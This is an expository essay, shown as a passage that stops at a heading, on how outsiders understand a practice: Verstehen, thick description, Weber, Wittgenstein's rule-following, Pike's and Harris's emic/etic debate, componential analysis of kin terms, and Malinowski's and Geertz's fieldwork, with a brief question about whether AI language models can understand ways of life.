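# Understanding a way of life from outside: Verstehen, emic accounts and AI as an observer

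## What it means to understand a practice from inside

*Verstehen* is the German word for "understanding". Philosophers and social scientists use it more narrowly, for grasping an action through the meaning it has for the person who does it. The idea took shape in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when scholars were arguing over how far history and the social sciences should resemble the natural sciences. It matters most when somebody studies a practice they did not grow up with. A practice here means a shared activity with its own standards of correctness, such as consulting an oracle, performing a ritual or blaming a neighbour. Participants are held to those standards. An outsider studying the practice can record every movement the participants make without knowing what they take themselves to be doing.

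### The wink and the twitch

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, though most readers know it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). In Geertz's version, two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is sending a conspiratorial signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but only the second boy is performing an action. To describe that action, an observer has to mention things no camera can record: the boy moves his eyelid on purpose, to send a particular message to a particular person, in an established code, without the others present knowing.

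Ryle argued that the second boy, who winks, does not perform a separate inner act in addition to contracting his eyelid. Where a public code makes contracting an eyelid count as a signal, contracting it on purpose is winking. If he is right, an outsider who misses the wink does so because they don't know the code, which is public and can be learned, and not because they can't see into the boy's head.

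A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and he may first practise at home in front of a mirror. His eyelid moves as the other boys' did. The wink he is mocking may itself have been a fake, meant to make outsiders suspect a conspiracy where there was none. In Ryle's terms, a thin description of the boy at the mirror is that he is rapidly contracting his right eyelid, while a thick description is that he is practising a parody of a friend's fake wink. Geertz adopted the term "thick description" for what anthropologists produce in the field.

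Scholars dispute whether a thick description still describes anything. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, argues that Ryle's essays contain a more modest idea than the one Geertz made famous. On this reading, Ryle thinks there is one act, and the layers are all in the account of it. For example, an officer cannot order a soldier just to obey. He has to order a specific action, such as lowering arms, and once the soldier does that on his order, the soldier has obeyed and has nothing more to do. Geertz holds that an anthropologist's data are the anthropologist's constructions of other people's constructions. Descombes replies that this leaves nothing descriptive, because the facts must be able to contradict a description.

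Descombes seems to be right on this point, and Geertz's own version of the story supports him. An observer can be wrong about what an action means. "He winked" is false if the boy has a tic, however well a wink would have fitted the scene, and Geertz himself remarks that anyone whose twitch has been taken for a wink knows how large the difference is.

### Explaining and understanding

The contrast between explanation and understanding (*Verstehen*) goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911). He held that the natural sciences explain events by bringing them under causal laws, whereas the core task of the human sciences, from literary study to economics, is understanding. He thought causal explanation had a place in psychology and economics, but a limited one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) describes an 1894 essay in which he distinguished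 explaining, which is purely intellectual, from understanding, which takes "the cooperation of all the powers of the mind".

Dilthey moved away from this idea, which can sound like a recipe for feeling one's way into other people. By 1900 he was arguing that we know other people only from outside, through signs we perceive with our senses, and that understanding works back from these signs to an "inside". He thought we must understand ourselves in the same way. In 1910 he added that the inside need not be anybody's state of mind. A state's statutes, for example, express a general way of regulating human relations, and someone who reads them for the moods of individual legislators misreads them. This is close to Ryle's public code.

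Dilthey also distinguished two levels of understanding. Elementary understanding relies on the meanings a community attaches to things, which its members absorb from early childhood. A room with chairs arranged in it makes sense to us at once because we grew up with rooms like it. Higher understanding begins when an ambiguity or apparent contradiction makes the common meaning fail, and the interpreter has to look for a wider context and draw inferences. Participants mostly rely on elementary understanding and turn to the higher level when something puzzles them. An outsider has to start at the higher level, inferring the meanings that participants learned as children.

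Max Weber, a founder of sociology, wanted the field to combine the understanding and explanation that Dilthey had contrasted. In *Definition of Sociology*, he described it as a science that interprets social action in order to explain its course and effects. By "action" he meant behaviour to which the person behaving attaches a meaning. He was interested in the meaning people actually attach, whether or not it is "correct" by some other standard, so a sociologist in his sense can study an oracle without first settling whether oracles work.

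Weber distinguished direct from explanatory understanding. Anyone who watches a woodcutter can see directly that he is chopping wood, but not why. He may be working for a wage, laying in firewood for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. Explanatory understanding means placing the act in the right one of these wider contexts. Direct understanding is easy in this case because most observers know what an axe is for. An outsider watching an unfamiliar ritual may lack even direct understanding and not know what act was performed.

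Weber wrote, in a line he set in quotation marks, that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." He thought that imagining oneself in another's place helps greatly, but that understanding does not depend on it. The further other people's ultimate values lie from the observer's own, the harder it becomes to share them in imagination. The observer may then have to settle for a purely intellectual grasp of those values or, where even that fails, accept them as given facts and try to follow the action from there. His examples of such difficult cases were unusual acts of religious and charitable zeal and, for people who reject the doctrine, the fanaticism of some believers in the "rights of man".

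Weber's other demand, which is easier to overlook, is that interpretations be checked against what people do. An interpretation can make perfect sense and still be false, so until somebody checks it, it remains "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis". Weber gave several reasons to distrust unchecked interpretations. People's conscious motives may hide the real ones even from themselves. Actions that look alike to an observer may have quite different motives. And when motives conflict, often only the outcome shows which was stronger.

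Gresham's Law, the rule that undervalued money disappears from circulation, passes Max Weber's check because people looking after their own interests would act that way, and statistics on the money in circulation bear it out. Weber was less comfortable with the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea shaped the whole character of Western civilisation. The only direct test is how the Persians behaved in places where they won, so the theory otherwise depends on its plausibility.

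A good account has to meet two standards, which Weber called adequacy on the level of meaning and causal adequacy. For example, the correct solution of a sum is adequate in meaning because it follows the norms of calculation. A causally adequate account of people doing sums would give the probability that they get the answer right or wrong, including the mistakes they typically make. Weber considered a regularity that nobody can make sense of an incomprehensible statistic, however exact, and an interpretation that makes sense still doesn't explain people's behavior unless it can be shown to bear on what they usually do.

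The first standard has a difficulty that Weber did not pursue. He wrote that an interpretation is adequate in meaning when its parts form a typical whole "according to our habitual modes of thought and feeling". A sociologist studying his own society has roughly the same habits as the participants, but an outsider who relies on his own habits may be misled.

### Going on in the same way

An example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* shows how deep this difficulty goes. A teacher trains a pupil to write out number series on command. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the teacher tests him on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he does not see the problem. He thought this was what he was meant to do, and he says that he went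 on in the same way.

Pointing back at the earlier examples will not help, because the pupil got all of those right. He may naturally take the order as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". That rule and the ordinary one agree on every number up to 1,000, which is as far as the teacher had tested him. Testing him up to 2,000 would expose this misunderstanding, but he could still have another that first appears at 2,002, because any finite stretch of a series fits more than one rule.

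Saying that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000 does not settle what was right. The teacher probably never thought about that step, and certainly did not think about every step in an infinite series. He may have meant something general, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, but the pupil can misapply those words just as he misapplied "+2". The same is true of any further instruction, because somebody has to know how to use it.

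Wittgenstein concluded that grasping a rule cannot always be a matter of interpreting it. Rules can still guide people. A signpost, for instance, guides walkers because there is a settled custom of using signposts and people train each other in it. Someone who is repeatedly asked to justify how they follow a rule eventually runs out of justifications and can only say, "This is simply what I do." Following a rule is a practice in this sense, and people can think they are following a rule when they are not. People who share a practice agree in their definitions and, by and large, in their judgements. Similarly, what people do counts as measuring only if they get roughly constant results. Wittgenstein described this as agreement in "form of life", his term for the shared activities and responses within which words and rules have their sense.

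In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer who arrives in an unknown country with a strange language and has to work out when the people there are giving orders, obeying them or rebelling. He says the explorer can rely on the common behaviour of mankind. If the sounds people made had no regular connection with what they did, there would be nothing to learn, and we would not call it a language. The philosopher Peter Winch later built on these remarks in his account of what it takes to understand another society.

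An observer's notebook of past rulings on what counts as an insult, for example, fits many ways of ruling on the next case, however long the notebook grows. The participants share a sense of which way is "the same", though they may be unable to put it into words. Wittgenstein invented the pupil to show what could happen, so the example is not evidence of how often real outsiders go wrong. Children also learn from a finite number of examples, and nearly all of them write 1002, because they respond to the training as their teachers once did. We have to find out case by case how far an outsider responds in the same way.

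### Reporting, judging and sharing

"Understanding from inside" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. The names used here are not standard. Reporting is stating the participants' reasons and categories. Judging is deciding new cases as the participants would. Sharing is being moved by what moves the participants.

Wittgenstein's pupil can report without being able to judge. If asked what he is doing, he could answer "adding 2", in the teacher's own words. He goes wrong only at a case nobody has shown him. The remark about Caesar amounts to a claim that a historian can do without sharing. Dilthey had a separate word, "re-experiencing", for something close to sharing, in which a reader follows events forward as if living through them. He thought of it as a step beyond understanding. Even then, the reader of a poem relives the experience of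 an ideal speaker invented by the poet, which may differ from anything the poet went through.

A non-believer who has cooked for many years in a kosher kitchen can report that Jewish dietary law forbids mixing meat with milk, and that observant Jews keep the rule because they take it to be God's command. She can also judge new cases. When a supplier offers a beef sausage that no one has given her a ruling on, she reads on the label that it contains a milk protein and sends it back, as the rabbi who supervises the kitchen would have done. But she does not feel bound by the law herself. At home she eats a cheeseburger without any sense of having done wrong, and feels nothing like what a devout customer would feel on learning that he had eaten one by mistake. She has the first two kinds of understanding and lacks the third, which is roughly the position Weber had in mind when he wrote of grasping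 values intellectually.

Taking part in a practice also does not guarantee that one can explain it. A man raised in the faith may recoil from the cheeseburger but have little to say when a visitor asks him why. Weber warned that even an honest person's account of his own motives has only relative value, and that much traditional conduct lies on the border between meaningful action and mere reaction. The kosher kitchen is also an easier case for the outsider than some others, because its rules are explicit and there is a rabbi to ask. It is less clear that someone completely unmoved by cruelty or shame could reliably judge what counts as cruel or shameful in a community.

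Which of the three can an outsider acquire, and how? How could anyone tell? The last question is hard because a person who can only report on a practice may for a long time sound exactly like someone who shares it.

People now ask the same question about AI, because they consult language models about how to live. These systems are trained to predict text and then adjusted to answer people. They never had the childhood among other people in which, on Dilthey's account, human beings learn the meanings that everything else depends on.

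## Finding the distinctions that matter to the participants

To report a practice correctly, an outsider has to find out which differences matter to the people taking part in it. By the mid-twentieth century, linguists had a procedure for doing this with the sounds of a language. In 1954 Kenneth Pike, a linguist at the University of Michigan, proposed extending it to everything else people do.

Pike had practical reasons to care about the problem. He worked with the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages, including unwritten ones. Anyone writing down an unwritten language has to decide which of its sounds need separate letters, and an outsider can't reliably judge that by ear.

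### The minimal-pair test

Phonetics describes speech sounds by how the body produces them, including whether the vocal cords vibrate, what the tongue does, and whether a puff of air follows. Its symbols apply to any language, so a phonetician can record that the French *cher* and the English *sheep* begin with the same sound. Phonemics studies which of these differences the speakers of a particular language use to tell words apart.

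To find out whether a difference between two sounds matters to speakers of a language, a linguist changes one sound in a word and asks a native speaker whether it is still the same word. Changing the r in "rip" to an l gives "lip", which English speakers hear as a different word, so r and l are separate phonemes in English. Two words that differ in a single sound, like these, form a minimal pair. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) point out in *Emic and etic* that a Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" quite differently. A recording would show this, yet English speakers hear the same word. The difference may tell them where the speaker grew up, but it does not separate one English word from another.

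People may be unaware of a difference they make all day. Most English speakers have never noticed that the first p in "paper" comes with a puff of air and the second has hardly any. In Hindi, the same puff distinguishes *pal*, a moment, from *phal*, a fruit. So an observer cannot tell from the sound alone whether the puff matters to the speakers.

Some linguists, following Leonard Bloomfield, wanted to study language without referring to speakers' minds. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, the anthropologist Marvin Harris (1976) answered that the test for phonemes depends on them, because a speaker has to judge whether two sounds are the same word. The speaker only has to make this judgment, without explaining it or even knowing that languages have phonemes.

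Similar comparisons can identify larger pieces of a language. Pike (1957), in *Language and Life Part II*, prints "YesterdayJohncametothehouse" and "Isawtheboyasherantothehouse" without spaces, much as a foreigner might hear them. A foreigner who knew roughly what each sentence meant could pick out "tothehouse" as the part they share in both sound and meaning. He would need to compare more sentences to divide it into words.

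### Breakfast as a unit

Pike coined "etic" and "emic" by cutting "phon-" from "phonetic" and "phonemic". An etic description uses categories that the observer has devised in advance to fit any society. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one society treat as significant, consciously or not. In one of Pike's examples, two speakers make identical statements in a parliament, one to get a bill passed and the other to filibuster it. The statements are etically the same but emically different, much like Ryle's twitch and wink.

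Pike used breakfast as a running example in *Language in Relation to a Unified Theory*, the book that set out his full scheme. Suppose an observer who has never come across breakfast is staying with an American family. She first needs to know what breakfast contrasts with. People can eat together in the morning without having breakfast, for instance when they finish a birthday cake while waiting for a taxi, and the family can tell her which occasions count as breakfast. In Pike's scheme, a unit of behaviour combines a form with a purpose, as a word combines a sound with a meaning.

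She also needs to know how far breakfast can vary and still be breakfast. If porridge replaces the cereal, the family will say that nothing important has changed. The porridge and the cereal are variants, like the Scottish and London r. If she suggests onion soup, they may hesitate. The order of events matters too, and Pike described it as a series of slots. Orange juice normally comes before cereal, just as the collection plate follows the sermon in a church service. She can check a slot by asking whether it would be odd to reverse the order.

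The procedure transfers fairly well to breakfast, because the family has a word for it and can usually say at once whether something counts. It is harder to apply to some other behaviour. A linguist can show that p and b contrast without asking what p is for, because a phoneme has no meaning of its own. But a ceremony has a purpose, which the people performing it may disagree about or be unable to state. Pike also took the comparison with language very far, likening kinship groups to phonemes, voluntary associations to the smallest meaningful parts of words, and the total activity of a college football team to a sentence. It is hard to think of a question for a native speaker whose answer would support these comparisons.

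### Asking and watching

Harris wanted a definition that would tell observers what to do. Pike had written that units differ emically only when they "elicit different responses from people acting within the system". Harris held that an observer cannot find these differences by watching how people react as events unfold, because watching produces only etic distinctions. To find out what people think, she has to talk with them. On his account, emic findings therefore come from questioning participants, known as informants, while etic findings may draw on informants but do not have to.

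Harris's example comes from his fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, where he noticed some children coming to school or to the weekly market wearing only one shoe. He asked the children and their parents about it, and they told him that two shoes were better. The children wore one each because siblings were sharing a pair, which saved poor households money. Without asking, an observer could reasonably have guessed that the children liked going barefoot and so preferred one shoe to two.

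He might have worked out that the children were sharing shoes by watching for longer, since sooner or later he would have seen a brother and sister wearing the left and right shoe of the same pair. Harris allowed that observers can make such inferences, but he worried that strangers fill the gaps with their own projections, which seeing a child walk to market in one shoe would not correct.

Questioning participants may be just as necessary in the observer's own culture. Researchers videotaped family life in New York households and counted what they called requests. Between 10:50 and 11:24 one morning, a mother told her eight-year-old son twelve times to leave the dog alone and, during the same scene, thirteen times to turn down the radio or keep his hands off it. In the households studied up to then, people ignored requests about one and a half times as often as they complied with them. Any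 English speaker can recognise the mother's words as requests, and Harris treated this surface meaning as etic. It was less clear whether she expected her son to obey, since she could have turned the radio off herself. She may have wanted only to show disapproval, and the boy may have thought she wasn't serious, or thought she was and rejected her authority. Harris argued that only questions could decide between these readings, and that mother and son might give different answers.

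Some participants can state their rules, as poker players can recite the rules of poker. Where people cannot state a rule, the observer can put cases to them, asking "Is this the same as that?" or "What ought you to do in these circumstances?", and work out the rule from their answers. Linguists use this method to find out whether speakers treat the two p's in "paper" as the same sound.

An interview can produce emic or etic findings, depending on whether it uses the informant's categories or the researcher's. The anthropologist Roger Sanjek, whose work Harris cites, showed that there are two ways to map the people in someone's life. A researcher can ask informants who matters to them, which produces an emic list because the informants judge who is important. She can also press them to recall everyone they dealt with, important or not, but that list is etic because she chose the category.

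Harris also warned about emic questioning in an earlier book, where he wrote that the ethnographer "teaches the informant how to teach the ethnographer to think in appropriate ...". A visitor who keeps asking whether two things are the same may get a tidy set of distinctions that nobody had drawn before she arrived. This objection has little force in the shoe case, because the families' answer was not what a visitor would have guessed.

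### The calves that died

The participants' own account explained what Harris had seen in Brazil, but not what he found in southern India. Farmers there told him that they treated and fed male and female calves alike, yet his statistics showed that the males were significantly more likely to die. The farmers said this was because males are weaker.

Harris had another explanation, which Mostowlansky and Rota summarise. The Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle was dominant in the area, but farmers there had no use for male animals to pull loads. So they got rid of male calves by neglect, pulling them away from their mothers' teats. On this account, people still professed the prohibition, but which calves lived depended on economic conditions.

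If Harris had only asked questions, he would have believed that farmers fed their calves equally. This is a strong argument for counting as well as asking, and Weber made the same argument when he insisted on checking interpretations against what people do. But Harris concluded more than his counts establish. Saying that the farmers culled their calves suggests that they did it on purpose, and by Harris's own rule nobody can infer a purpose from behaviour. The farmers may have been hiding what they did, deceiving themselves, or following a routine whose overall effect they had never worked out. Nor do the deaths alone refute their claim that males are weaker. A comparison with districts where farmers plough with oxen would help, since naturally weaker males should die more often there too.

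### Whose categories are the observer's?

Pike and Harris agreed that an observer has to start with etic categories, but disagreed about their purpose. Pike saw them as a means of finding the emic ones. A linguist arrives with a general list of sounds, discovers which ones matter, and discards the rest. He thought an emic description of behaviour should likewise replace the etic one, "in principle, but probably never in practice". Harris wanted to keep both descriptions in order to explain why they sometimes match, as with the shoes, and sometimes do not, as with the calves.

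Pike also made a more damaging argument, that scientists grow up in a linguistic environment like everybody else and may not notice how local their own point of view is. If so, their etic categories are just the emic categories of the scientific community. Pike and Harris debated this in 1988 in front of about six hundred anthropologists in Phoenix, Arizona. Harris warned that on Pike's view anthropologists would have to abandon the notion of etics, "along with all hope of achieving a science of human social life". He granted that scientists have their own emics but thought it was special, because they shape it to compare societies and explain how they differ. He said etic categories should be judged by what they contribute to theories that can predict such differences or explain past ones.

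Pike and Harris can both be right, because Pike's point is about where scientists get their categories and Harris's is about how well those categories work. A category with a parochial origin may still pick out something that explains a great deal, but this has to be shown for each category. "Dead calf" is an easy case, since the farmers would have counted the same carcasses. "Household" or "religion" is much more likely to bring in assumptions from the observer's own society.

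A dispute about the islands of Truk (today Chuuk), in the western Pacific, shows how much the choice of distinctions can matter. John Fischer and Ward Goodenough, both American anthropologists, classified married couples there by where they lived. In some households a married man lived with his father, who in turn lived with his own mother-in-law. Fischer classified these households as patrilocal, meaning that the couple lives with the husband's father. Goodenough classified them as avunculocal, meaning that the couple lives with the husband's mother's brother, even though this uncle lived somewhere else.

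This makes more sense if one looks at the household as the islanders might. People on Truk traditionally belonged to their mother's family line. The father had moved in with his wife's mother, so if his wife was also the young man's mother, the young man was living among the women of his own line as well as with his father. Someone who goes to live with his mother's brother also lives with his own line, and Goodenough thought the young man's arrangement amounted to this. He later attributed his disagreement with Fischer to their different ideas of what people on Truk think they are choosing when they decide where to live.

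Harris described Fischer's strategy as implicitly etic and Goodenough's as explicitly emic, but he did not think the emic classification was better. Goodenough had argued that patrilocal residence could occur on Truk only after a fundamental change in cultural principles, but the anthropologist Glenn Petersen pointed out that residence there was shifting, perhaps towards the patrilocal pattern. This seems to be a weakness in Goodenough's approach, because if the observer uses the traditional principle to classify every household, no household can count as evidence that people are giving the principle up. The remedy is to go back and ask people again. If young men on Truk had started saying that they lived where they did because it was their father's house, that would also have been an emic finding.

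### Sorting relatives

*Componential Analysis*, an encyclopaedia article, dates the more formal method of that name to Goodenough's 1951 study of how people on Truk classify their kin. The analyst collects all the words in some area of life and looks for the smallest set of distinctions, or components, that separates each word from the others. Other anthropologists applied the method to colour words, but kinship remained the favourite subject.

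The method is easiest to follow with English kinship terms. As in the minimal-pair test, we can start with "uncle", for a mother's brother, and change one thing at a time. A mother's sister is an "aunt", so sex matters. A grandmother's brother is a "great-uncle", so generation matters. A father's brother is still an "uncle", so the side of the family does not matter, and neither does his age relative to the parent. Hindi speakers do make the last two distinctions, calling a mother's brother *mama*, a father's younger brother *chacha* and a father's older brother *tau*.

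In 1909 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber listed eight distinctions that kinship vocabularies use, including sex, generation, relative age and the difference between relatives by blood and by marriage. A fieldworker can use the list like a phonetic alphabet, to see which differences might matter before she learns which do. Goodenough therefore considered it etic. Harris insisted that it was emic because Kroeber had built it from distinctions in the minds of the people who used the words. Goodenough's description seems closer to how fieldworkers use the list. An English speaker who had never thought to ask whether a relative is on the mother's or father's side will ask because the distinction is on Kroeber's list, and will then learn from informants whether it matters to them.

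Sex and generation are not enough to distinguish the common English words for blood relatives, because a father and an uncle are both men of the generation above. The analysis needs a third component, and at least two would work. One separates the immediate family from all other relatives, and another measures how far a relative is from the direct line between parents and children.

| Words | Generation | By immediate family | By line of descent |
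|---|---|---|---|
| father, mother | one above | inside | on the line |
| son, daughter | one below | inside | on the line |
| brother, sister | the same | inside | one step off |
| uncle, aunt | one above | outside | one step off |
| nephew, niece | one below | outside | one step off |
| cousin | the same | outside | two steps off |

Sex then separates the two words in each row, except that English speakers use "cousin" for both sexes. With either component, every relative in the table gets the right word. But the two analyses group relatives differently. A brother belongs with a father if English speakers sort by immediate family, but with an uncle if they sort by line of descent.

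### More than one analysis fits

Robbins Burling, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, made this a general objection in *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964). Other anthropologists had noticed that a set of words sometimes has more than one solution. As far as he knew, none had considered how many are logically possible, or how that number affects the claim that an analysis reveals how people think.

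Even four kinship terms can be analyzed in many ways. "Father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and an analysis is a set of such divisions that together distinguish all four words. Dividing them by sex and by generation is one such analysis. An odd division that puts father and daughter in one group and mother and son in the other also works when combined with either sex or generation. That makes three analyses with two divisions each. Another sixteen use three divisions, none of which can be dropped, for a total of nineteen. For the eleven words in the table, there are 1,023 ways to make even a single division.

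Nobody believes that English speakers group fathers with daughters when they choose these words, but the words alone do not rule it out. An outsider analysing an unfamiliar language may not know which divisions are silly. The same problem arises with Wittgenstein's pupil, because any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule.

Burling thought such analyses had a limited but real value. In a later paper he argued that such rules should be judged by how well they account for what can be observed, and that whether they are psychologically real is a separate question. Harris disagreed. He said that a rule need not be in the participants' heads if the aim is only to summarise or predict where they live and how they make up their households, but that it must be if the aim is to explain how they classify their relatives.

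Harris proposed choosing between rival rules by using them to predict what informants will say next. An observer who learns that a people forbid sex between close relatives might predict they will also agree that a man must not marry his mother's brother's daughter. If they disagree, her version of the rule was wrong, even if it fitted everything they had told her before. An analyst could test the analyses of the English words in the same way, by asking whether a brother is more like a father or an uncle. Most English speakers would presumably say a father, which would count in favour of the immediate-family analysis. Harris complained that many analysts never ran such tests because they worked in New Haven from published lists of Trobriand kin terms, whose informants were anonymous or dead.

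His reply reduces Burling's problem but doesn't remove it. Each new question eliminates some of the rival analyses, but no number of questions is guaranteed to leave only one. Harris accepted this, and said that two rules which predict equally well must be credited with equal psychological reality. That is awkward as a claim about what is in somebody's head, because the person may be using one rule and not the other. It matters much less to an outsider who only wants to get the next case right, since she can use either analysis if both give the same answer to every question that comes up.

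### What the answers are good for

Someone who has worked through a people's kin terms in this way can report their categories and also judge some new cases. She will usually pick the right word for a relative nobody has mentioned before, and the participants can correct her if she doesn't. This works because people answer such questions quickly and mostly agree. But there is no short list of components for judging whether a nephew has shown his uncle enough respect. The participants may argue about it, and the answer may depend on a tone of voice or on something that happened at a wedding ten years ago.

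The procedure does not teach an observer to perceive the distinctions as participants do. A Japanese speaker can learn that "rip" and "lip" begin with different phonemes in English, explain the difference correctly to a class and still struggle to hear it. Pike devoted a section of his book to the difficulties people have in learning to react emically to an alien system. An English speaker can also use *mama* and *chacha* correctly and still see both men simply as uncles.

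## Learning a practice by living and talking with the people who have it

The Polish-born anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski arrived on the south coast of New Guinea in 1914 with no fieldwork experience and only pidgin English to ask questions in. He recalled in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) that he began by watching people make things and learning the names of their tools. When he could learn no more that way, he took a village census, wrote down genealogies, drew plans and collected kinship terms, but all of this remained "dead material" that he could get nobody to interpret. He learned next to nothing about religion and sorcery. The European residents he met were little help, although some had lived there for years.

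Malinowski did better once he lived among the people he was studying. Between 1915 and 1918 he spent long periods in the Trobriand Islands, off the eastern end of New Guinea. He studied the Kula, in which islanders sail long distances to trade shell valuables with partners on other islands. Hann and James note in *Argonauts Revisited* that many scholars still regard his book, *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*, as the foundation of modern ethnographic method.

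### Malinowski's rules

Malinowski's most basic rule was to camp in the village, away from other Europeans. A fieldworker who lodges with a trader can go back to the trader's house when he tires of asking questions. If he has nowhere else to go, he takes a solitary walk and then, out of loneliness, joins the villagers, so he hears them talk when they are not answering his questions. In the village of Omarakana, quarrels, illnesses and magical rites took place on Malinowski's doorstep, and he found that people talked most freely about an event while they were still excited by it. The villagers lost interest in him, or at least came to accept him as "a necessary evil or nuisance, mitigated by donations of tobacco".

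The villagers also corrected Malinowski's repeated breaches of etiquette, and in time he acquired some feeling for what they considered good and bad manners. Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, needed a teacher to correct him at exactly that step, and a village has many people who can do this. Their corrections gave Malinowski a modest ability to judge manners, which he had not gained from compiling lists and genealogies.

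He also had to learn the language. At first he translated people's statements as he wrote them down, but this lost whatever was distinctive about them. He began to keep important phrases in Kiriwinian, the language of Omarakana, and ended up taking all his notes in it, word for word. Scholars who knew the language better than he did could then find things in the notes that he had missed.

Malinowski thought it useless to ask people general questions, such as how they punish criminals. When he asked about an actual crime, they became indignant, took sides and remembered similar cases. Harris also recommended asking informants about cases, but a real quarrel shows where participants disagree, which a set of questions about kin terms can hide.

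He also insisted on recording ordinary things that no informant would think to mention, such as how people prepared their food, the tone of conversation around the fire, and who liked whom. He called these the imponderabilia of actual life. They matter because the outline of a custom does not show how much it means to the people who follow it. Two villages might perform the same ceremony, one in earnest and the other out of habit, and an observer could tell the difference only by watching how people behaved during it. Malinowski advised fieldworkers to start a diary of such details early, because they would stop noticing these things once the place was familiar. He also advised them to put the notebook away sometimes and join in.

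Malinowski thought readers were entitled to know what a fieldworker had seen and what he had only heard about, so he printed a list of the Kula events he had witnessed. The list includes his failed attempt to sail to the island of Kitava with the chief of Omarakana in September 1915, and three expeditions to Kitava that autumn that he only recorded departing. He followed one large expedition in 1918, but much of what he knew about the Kula came from conversation.

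Malinowski described the goal of this work as grasping "the native's point of view, his relation to life". He also hoped to share that point of view by feeling what these people lived by, but his evidence for this was weaker. He wrote that a man in a society where women have several husbands cannot feel the same jealousy as a strictly monogamous man, and admitted that the example was crude. He was inferring what a man feels from how his society arranges marriage, and living in the village should make such guesses unnecessary.

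### Understanding without much fellow feeling

Malinowski kept a private diary in the field, and his widow let it be published in 1967. In it he was rude about the islanders and often wished he were somewhere else. The scandal that followed was mostly about his character, but Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, thought the diary raised a more interesting problem about knowledge. Anthropologists had supposed that a good fieldworker has an extraordinary ability to think and feel like the people he studies, and the man who had done most to create this belief evidently lacked that ability. "What happens to verstehen when einfühlen disappears?" Geertz asked. *Einfühlen* is German for feeling one's way into another person.

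Geertz answered that a fieldworker can do without it, because the job is to find out "what the devil they think they are up to". He borrowed two terms from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people use without effort to describe what they and their fellows see, feel and think, such as "love" or, for Hindus, "caste". Specialists use experience-distant concepts, such as "social stratification", for their own purposes. The distinction resembles that between emic and etic, but Geertz treated it as a matter of degree, with "phobia" further from experience than "fear". He thought an anthropologist needs both kinds. With only the participants' concepts, she would write about witchcraft as a witch would, and with only specialist concepts she would write about it as a geometer would.

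One of Geertz's examples of an experience-near concept is the Balinese *lek*, usually translated as "shame", though he thought it closer to stage fright. The Balinese identify each other by titles, kinship terms and other labels that place a person in a fixed pattern of roles. They have only four birth-order names, so a fifth child is "first-born" again, and a stillborn child uses up a name like any other. On Geertz's account, *lek* is the fear of botching the public performance that one's place requires, so that the individual shows through the role. He reached this interpretation by going back and forth between details such as the names and a general picture of Balinese life as theatre, using each to make sense of the other, rather than by imagining himself Balinese. Someone learning baseball does much the same, since they cannot know what a catcher's mitt is without some idea of the game.

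The details fit the picture, but Weber would have called it a plausible hypothesis, and Geertz admitted that such sweeping characterisations are somewhat implausible. He did not test this one in the essay, but it should be testable. If *lek* is stage fright, people should not feel it about a mistake they made while alone, but if it is closer to shame, they might.

The diary is also weaker evidence than his question suggests. In *Argonauts*, Malinowski wrote that he enjoyed the islanders' company and shared some of their games, and a man can insult his neighbours in private and still enjoy an evening with them. The diary casts doubt only on the need for extraordinary fellow feeling. Geertz considered the ordinary kind essential, because without it people will not put up with a fieldworker or talk to him.

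Geertz's own work in Java seems to have required more than reading symbols. He met a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a set smile, apologised formally for her absence, and used mystical techniques to try to level out his emotions. Javanese ideas about being smooth inside and out explain his behaviour. Many people could have told Geertz about those ideas, but he wrote that outsiders have to see something like this before they can take such a conception of the self seriously and appreciate its force.

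### What a newcomer lacks

In *The Stranger*, Alfred Schuetz (1944) looked at the problem from the newcomer's side. An Austrian sociologist who had emigrated to New York, he used the immigrant as his main example, but he also had in mind the bridegroom who wants his fiancée's family to accept him and the farmer's son who goes to college. Members of a group, he argued, get through the day by following recipes, which they use both to get what they want and to understand what other people following them are after. A railway passenger and a ticket agent each know roughly what the other will do, without needing to know anything else about each other. Such knowledge is patchy and often inconsistent, but members don't examine it because it works.

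A newcomer cannot rely on the group's unspoken knowledge as its members do. He brings ideas about the group from home, where people formed them without expecting any member of the group to respond. He has no settled position in the group, so he is like someone with a map who does not know where on it he is standing. He also has trouble telling what is typical, and may mistake one man's quirk for a custom or a clerk's routine politeness for personal warmth. He therefore needs explicit knowledge of what members do and why, which they have never had to put into words.

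Schuetz compared this to the difference between understanding a foreign language and commanding it. A foreigner can learn the vocabulary and grammar and follow what people tell him. To command the language freely, Schuetz wrote, one must have written love letters in it and know how to pray and curse in it. Even a small group has a private code that comes from its members' shared experiences. Passive understanding may be enough for reporting, but judging seems to need something closer to command, because the right remark for a particular person and occasion has to be worked out anew each time.

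*A Study in Xenological Phenomenology* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of strangeness in Schuetz's essay: other people's experiences are inaccessible, their knowledge is unfamiliar, and the group may not accept the newcomer. Living in a village gradually makes the knowledge familiar, but it may not make people's experiences accessible or lead the group to accept the newcomer. Experienced fieldworkers have run into both problems.

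### Grief and headhunting

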